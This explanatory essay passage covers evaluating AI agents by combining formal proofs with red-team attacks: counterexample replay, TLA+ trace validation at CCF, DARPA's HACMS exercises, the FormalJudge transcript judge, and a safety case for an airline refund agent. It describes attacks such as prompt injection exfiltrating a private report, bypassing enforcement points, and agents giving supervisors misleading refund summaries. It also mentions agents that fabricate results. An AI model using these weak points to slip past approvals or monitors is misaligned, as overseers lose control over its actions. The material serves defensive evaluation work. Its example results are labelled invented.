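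An operator can also use the chain to notice when its risk estimate has become unreliable. If the step from Current to Stale has happened 10% of the time for months and suddenly happens 40% of the time, perhaps because of a storm, a software update or an attack, the old estimate no longer applies. The operator then has a reason to investigate before many refunds go wrong.

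## Combining proofs and attacks in one evaluation

Proofs and attacks can each test something the other assumes. Engineers can run a solver's counterexample on the real tools, or check whether the formal model could have produced a trace recorded from the real system. They can also have attackers target the assumptions behind a proof, and use formal rules to judge what an agent did during an attack.

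### Replaying counterexamples on the real tools

A counterexample lists tool calls, their arguments and their results, so engineers can turn it into a test. They reset a copy of the tools to the starting state, make the same calls and compare each result with the one in the counterexample. They don't need to run the language model, because the counterexample already specifies every call.

Suppose the solver finds a trace in which the airline's payment service pays an approved $600 refund but reports a timeout. The agent tries again with the same approval, and the service pays a second time. If replaying the trace also ends in two payments, the fault is real. But if the test copy of the payment service never times out, the replay departs from the counterexample at the first payment and doesn't show whether the fault is real.

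Shivakumar and colleagues replayed Agenra's counterexample from the report task with a sending quota of two, and the tools did send Alice a second message. They also tried weakening the policy by dropping the rule on where the message body comes from, allowing other recipients, and removing the approval. Each change produced a violation that recurred when replayed on the tools.

If the formal model and the test agree, this sequence can happen on these tools. Agreement doesn't show that an agent would ever choose the sequence, or that the model includes everything else the tools can do. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the model may contain a result that the tool never produces, the test copy may differ from the live service, or the fault may depend on timing.

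Shivakumar and colleagues also made 67 systematic changes to policies. Seven changes allowed a forbidden action, which replays confirmed, and 24 blocked useful work (two did both). Another seven produced policies that the software couldn't read. For the remaining 31, the search gave the same verdict as before. Some of those changes may still matter, because the verdict shows only whether at least one violation and at least one useful trace exist.

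### Checking recorded traces against the formal model

A conformance test checks whether the real system and the formal model agree on the same trace. The test can replay a trace of the formal model on the real system, or it can check whether the formal model can reproduce a log of the real system, which is called trace validation. If the model can't reproduce the log, it doesn't match the system.

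*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how to check logs from a running program against a model written in TLA+, the language of OpenClaw's formal models. Programmers add code that writes a log entry whenever shared state changes, for example when a server sends a message. A script merges the logs from all the servers in time order. The model checker TLC then looks for a path through the formal model that matches the merged log, entry by entry.

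The log may leave out some variables, and TLC may fill these in with any values that fit. If *S* is the set of finite traces that the formal model allows, and *T* is the set of traces compatible with the log, the test is:

> *S* ∩ *T* ≠ ∅

At least one completion of the log must be a trace of the formal model. Requiring this of every completion would be too strict, because *T* also contains completions with values that the system never had.

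This leniency means that an incomplete log can hide a fault. For example, the refund tool resends its request when the payment service is slow, so one call can result in two payments. If the log includes the payment service's records, it contains one call and two payments, and a formal model in which each call makes one payment rejects it. If the log comes only from the enforcement point, it contains one call and one reply, and the model accepts it. In the extreme case described by Cirstea and colleagues, a log that records only its own length could pass.

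A rejected log needs interpretation too. Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every system they tried, with three kinds of cause:

- The program is wrong. In one example, a coordinator must wait until every database is ready before it commits a transaction. If it counts "ready" messages without recording who sent them, a database that repeats its message counts twice, and the coordinator commits too early.
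- The formal model is too strict. One forbade a server from sending an ordinary message to itself, which the program was allowed to do.
- The steps have different sizes. The program may do in one step what the formal model does in two.

When nothing matches the whole log, TLC can't return a counterexample, because no single trace can show why. It can show the longest stretch of the log that did match, so the engineer knows where to look.

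Detailed logs also greatly reduce the computation needed for the search. For a valid log of 90 entries from a system with 16 databases, TLC explored 91 states when the log recorded all variables and events. When it recorded only event names, TLC explored about 557,000 states using one search order and didn't finish within an hour using another.

The largest use was on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), software for cloud applications that can't trust the machines they run on. CCF's servers agree on the order of transactions using a protocol adapted from Raft, a well-known design. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* that the changes to Raft were large enough to make the result an unproven algorithm. The code had 63,000 lines of C++, and developers merged about 16 changes a week, so a single proof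 would soon have been out of date.

According to Cirstea and colleagues, the engineers wrote a formal model from the source code and corrected it using traces from CCF's existing tests. They then searched the corrected model and found serious violations of key safety properties. They turned the counterexamples into new tests, which confirmed previously unknown faults in the code. Howard and colleagues count six subtle bugs that the whole effort caught before they could affect production. Trace validation now runs automatically as the code changes.

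At CCF, the recorded traces made the formal model accurate enough that its counterexamples were worth testing, and those counterexamples led to behaviour that the old tests had missed. But the safety properties had to come from somewhere other than the code, because a formal model that engineers correct until it matches the program will also match the program's bugs.

Evaluators can use traces from attacks in the same way. Shivakumar and colleagues ran their attack trials before adding a rule that message bodies must come from the tool that removes private fields. No live attack exploited the missing rule, but when they replayed the recorded calls against the original policy, it let through five messages that the new rule blocks.

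Soni also replays traces through Antahkarana's formal model, and a release fails if the model rejects one. He reports that the model accepted a million traces, but these were synthetic traces of legal behaviour, so the result mainly shows that the model isn't too strict. The model did reject a trace he wrote by hand in which an action bypassed the control component. Validating real logs gives stronger evidence, but it covers only what has happened so far.

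### Aiming attackers at a proof's premises

The best-documented example is the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA paid researchers to rebuild the software of vehicles such as helicopters and drones using formal methods, and professional attackers to break it. *The HACMS program*, by the programme's managers Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), describes the first exercises. DARPA's *HACMS* covers the later ones on Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

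| Exercise | Attackers' access | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, original software | The vehicles, their documentation and source code | Six weeks | Serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | All source code and design documents, but wireless attacks only | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Rebuilt Little Bird | The modified system | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Rebuilt Little Bird, second round | Control of the software partition for the camera | After the six weeks | No escape from the partition |
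| Rebuilt Little Bird in flight | The same partition, with two test pilots aboard | During a flight | No escape from the partition |

In the first exercise, the attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. The researchers had proved that the rebuilt version drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that it has no memory errors, which attackers commonly use to break into other systems.

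Cofer, Gacek and colleagues add in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the attackers could read the formal models and the analysis results, so they could look for whatever the proofs had left out. Some gaps were already known. Anyone who stole an operator's identity could issue any command, and nobody could prevent radio jamming. The programme also assumed that the hardware was correct.

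The second round on Little Bird tested whether a verified operating system on one computer isolated the helicopter's flight computer from the outside world. The flight computer ran an unverified operating system, which Cofer and colleagues considered acceptable because of that isolation. If it failed, little else would protect the flight controls. DARPA gave the attackers a partition so that they would spend all their effort on breaking the isolation. An airline could run a similar test by letting testers submit any tool call they like, as if an attacker had already taken over the language model.

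DARPA says the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the partition. The guarantee depends on the hardware and on the untested parts of the build, and it covers only what the attackers' software can reach. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that attackers could still interrupt a camera over unprotected Wi-Fi. It also describes a camera on Little Bird that can fix a position on the ground for the helicopter to circle. Isolation can't ensure that the coordinates a camera sends through a permitted channel are correct.

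The exercises don't give a failure rate, because six weeks of expert work can't be counted as a number of independent attempts. The results are still impressive, given that attackers with the same amount of time had broken into every original vehicle. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and the researchers also gave it authentication, a new processor and a new software design. Some of the improvement would probably have come from those changes alone.

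### Judging recorded runs with formal rules

Thousands of attacks on an agent produce more transcripts than people can read, so evaluators often have a language model judge them. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between a language model and a solver. The model breaks the task into small factual questions and answers those that software can't answer directly from the log. It also writes rules in Dafny, the language used for the PocketFlow proof, and the solver checks whether the facts satisfy the rules.

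In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The check becomes:

> total cost ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, satisfied
>
> flight booked → check-in ≥ arrival: 15 March ≥ 16 March, violated

The verdict of "unsafe" is correct. But the second rule is weaker than the user's instruction, because a hotel stay starting on 18 March would satisfy it and leave the traveller without a room for two nights. The solver can't detect this because it is given only the formula.

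The main tests used agents built on seven language models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table shows the average results across the seven models.

| Benchmark | What the judge must detect | Language model alone | Language model writing Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe actions | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | Broken user constraints | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
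| Deceivers | Fabricated results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 16.6% over language-model judges. In their main results, the gains over the plain judge average slightly more, at 17.7 percentage points. On Deceivers, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents more than 90% of the time.

These percentages measure agreement with other language models. Zhou and colleagues determined the correct answer for each run by a majority vote of three models, each asked three times, and one of the three was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. A mistake the three models share would count as correct.

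The gain also can't come mainly from proving rules for all inputs. Zhou and colleagues argue that Dafny can do this while Python checks cover only specific executions, but a recorded run is a specific execution. Once its facts are fixed numbers and dates, a correct Python script and a solver must give the same answer. FormalJudge's advantage therefore probably comes from how it makes the language model divide up the task. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes chooses the wrong constraints or misreads the run.

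Ordinary code can check the airline's refunds by comparing payments with approvals, without a language model. A judge like FormalJudge is more useful for checking what the agent writes, such as a promise of a refund it can't pay. Even at the 93.7% rate, it would misjudge about 190 of 3,000 transcripts, so people would still have to read a sample, including some it had passed.

### A safety case for large refunds

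Evaluators can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The HACMS researchers had a tool that built such arguments. Cofer and colleagues use the example of a claim that an aircraft executes only unmodified commands from its ground station. The tool splits this into a claim about the encryption and a claim that every command passes through decryption before the aircraft acts on it. The tool also updates the argument when the design changes.

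Suppose the airline wants to make this claim about its rebooking agent: no refund above $500 goes out without a supervisor's approval. The claim needs five premises:

1. The formal rules say what the operator means.
2. No trace of the formal model breaks them.
3. Every refund passes through the enforcement point.
4. The tools do only what they declare.
5. The approvals are real.

The evidence for the first premise is a review in which supervisors decide some concrete cases before they see what the rules would do. The cases are a refund of exactly $500, one of £450, a $600 voucher, and two refunds of $300 on the same booking. The last case is the most likely to be a defeater, meaning a fact that makes the premise false. A rule that checks each refund separately allows both payments, but the operator may have meant the limit to cover the whole booking, and only the operator can decide whether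 it does.

The engineers use a solver to prove the second claim, that every refund above $500 uses up an unused approval for the same booking, amount and recipient. Because the policy checks this at each step, a proof by induction can cover sessions of any length. The engineers also search for a trace in which an approved $700 refund succeeds, to check that the policy doesn't block all large refunds. The proof could still succeed because the property is too weak. For example, a property that requires only that an approval exists would hold even if one approval covered ten refunds. To detect this, the engineers can run the solver on a deliberately broken formal model that never marks approvals as used. If the solver finds no violation, the property is too weak.

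Attackers test the third premise. They list every account and key that can move money, and try to use each one without going through the enforcement point. Afterwards, a script checks that every payment in the bank's records matches a call that the enforcement point allowed. The most likely defeater is a second route to the money, such as a payment key in a settings file that the agent can read.

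The fourth premise needs conformance tests. Engineers run each tool in a sandbox, including with slow replies and repeated requests, and check whether the changes to the accounts match the tool's declared effects. They may find that cancelling a booking triggers an automatic refund in another system. A supplier's update could introduce an undeclared effect like this after the tests.

For the fifth, testers attack both the software and the supervisors. They try to forge an approval, use one twice, and change a refund after a supervisor has approved it. They also send supervisors requests in which the agent's summary lists $60 but the actual call is for $600. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that Agenra's enforcement point checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but doesn't check whether the reviewer judged correctly. The most likely defeater is a supervisor who trusts the agent's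 summary.

### How strong the whole claim is

The results in this table are invented.

| Premise | Invented result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rules match the operator's meaning | Supervisors and rules agreed on 40 of 40 cases | Those 40 cases |
| No trace breaks the rules | The proof succeeded | Every trace of the formal model |
| Every refund is checked | No bypass in 3,000 attempts | A bypass rate below about 0.1% for similar attempts |
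| Tools do only what they declare | No undeclared effect in 600 tests of 12 tools | The versions and faults tested |
| Approvals are real | Supervisors approved 3 of 60 misleading requests | An error rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of 1.7% to 13.7% |

The 0.1% comes from the rule of three, and assumes independent attempts. It would be easy to publish the proof and the 3,000 clean attempts and leave the impression of a very safe system. But the claim holds only if all five premises do, so:

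> P(all five premises hold) ≤ the lowest P(premise holds) among the five

Here the supervisors are the weak point. An attacker who can put misleading requests in front of them has about a 5% chance of succeeding with each, and about an even chance of getting at least one approval in 14 independent tries. Testing ten times as many bypass attempts wouldn't change that. The airline would do better to change the approval screen so it takes the amount and recipient directly from the call, and then repeat the test with the supervisors.

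The airline can't add these percentages to get an overall risk, because one is a rate per bypass attempt and another is a rate per misleading request. The agreement on 40 chosen cases, which supports the first premise, doesn't give a probability.

The proof still removes a great deal of testing. The testers no longer have to search for harmful sequences of calls or for wordings that persuade the agent to propose a large refund. They can use their 3,000 attempts on routes around the enforcement point, which are easier to list than every possible email.

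It also covers cases that attacks on the agent don't reach. When Shivakumar and colleagues attacked agents built on three configurations of Claude, none of the 18 attacks in each group succeeded, with or without a guard, so those trials couldn't show whether the guard worked. An earlier trial with Qwen was more informative, because 15 of 20 attacks made the unguarded agent send the private report and none did with Agenra in place.

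A new language model may write more convincing summaries for supervisors, so the airline would have to repeat the approval test even though it could keep the proof.

Safety cases can also cover training, as in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The airline's argument depends little on how the language model works, because other software controls its access to the money. During training, however, the model itself keeps changing. A proof about permissions could establish limits on what it can reach from the training environment, but not on what it will be inclined to do after release.

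### What an evaluation report should state

A reader can judge a combined evaluation only if the report describes both the proof and the attacks precisely. The entries below continue the invented example.

| Item | Entry for the airline |
|---|---|
| Property | Every refund above $500 uses up an unused approval for the same booking, amount and recipient |
| Bound | None for the proof, which uses induction. The search for a successful refund covered up to 12 calls |
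| Assumptions | The other four premises, each with its evidence and a named person responsible for it |
| Software versions | The policy, formal model, solver, enforcement point, 12 tools, approval screen, language model and its instructions |
| Attacker access | Testers could read the source code and proof, submit any tool call and send emails, but couldn't log in to the servers |
| Attempts | 3,000 bypass attempts, revised after each failure, with no success. 60 misleading approval requests, with three successes |
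| Triggers for re-evaluation | Any change to a listed version, a new way to pay money, or a real trace that the formal model rejects |

An edited policy needs a new review and proof, an updated tool needs new conformance tests, and a new payment key needs new bypass attempts. If the airline changed its software as often as CCF's developers change theirs, about 16 times a week, it couldn't commission a six-week attack each time. It could run the proof and the trace checks automatically on every change, and use human attackers only for changes to payment routes and approvals.
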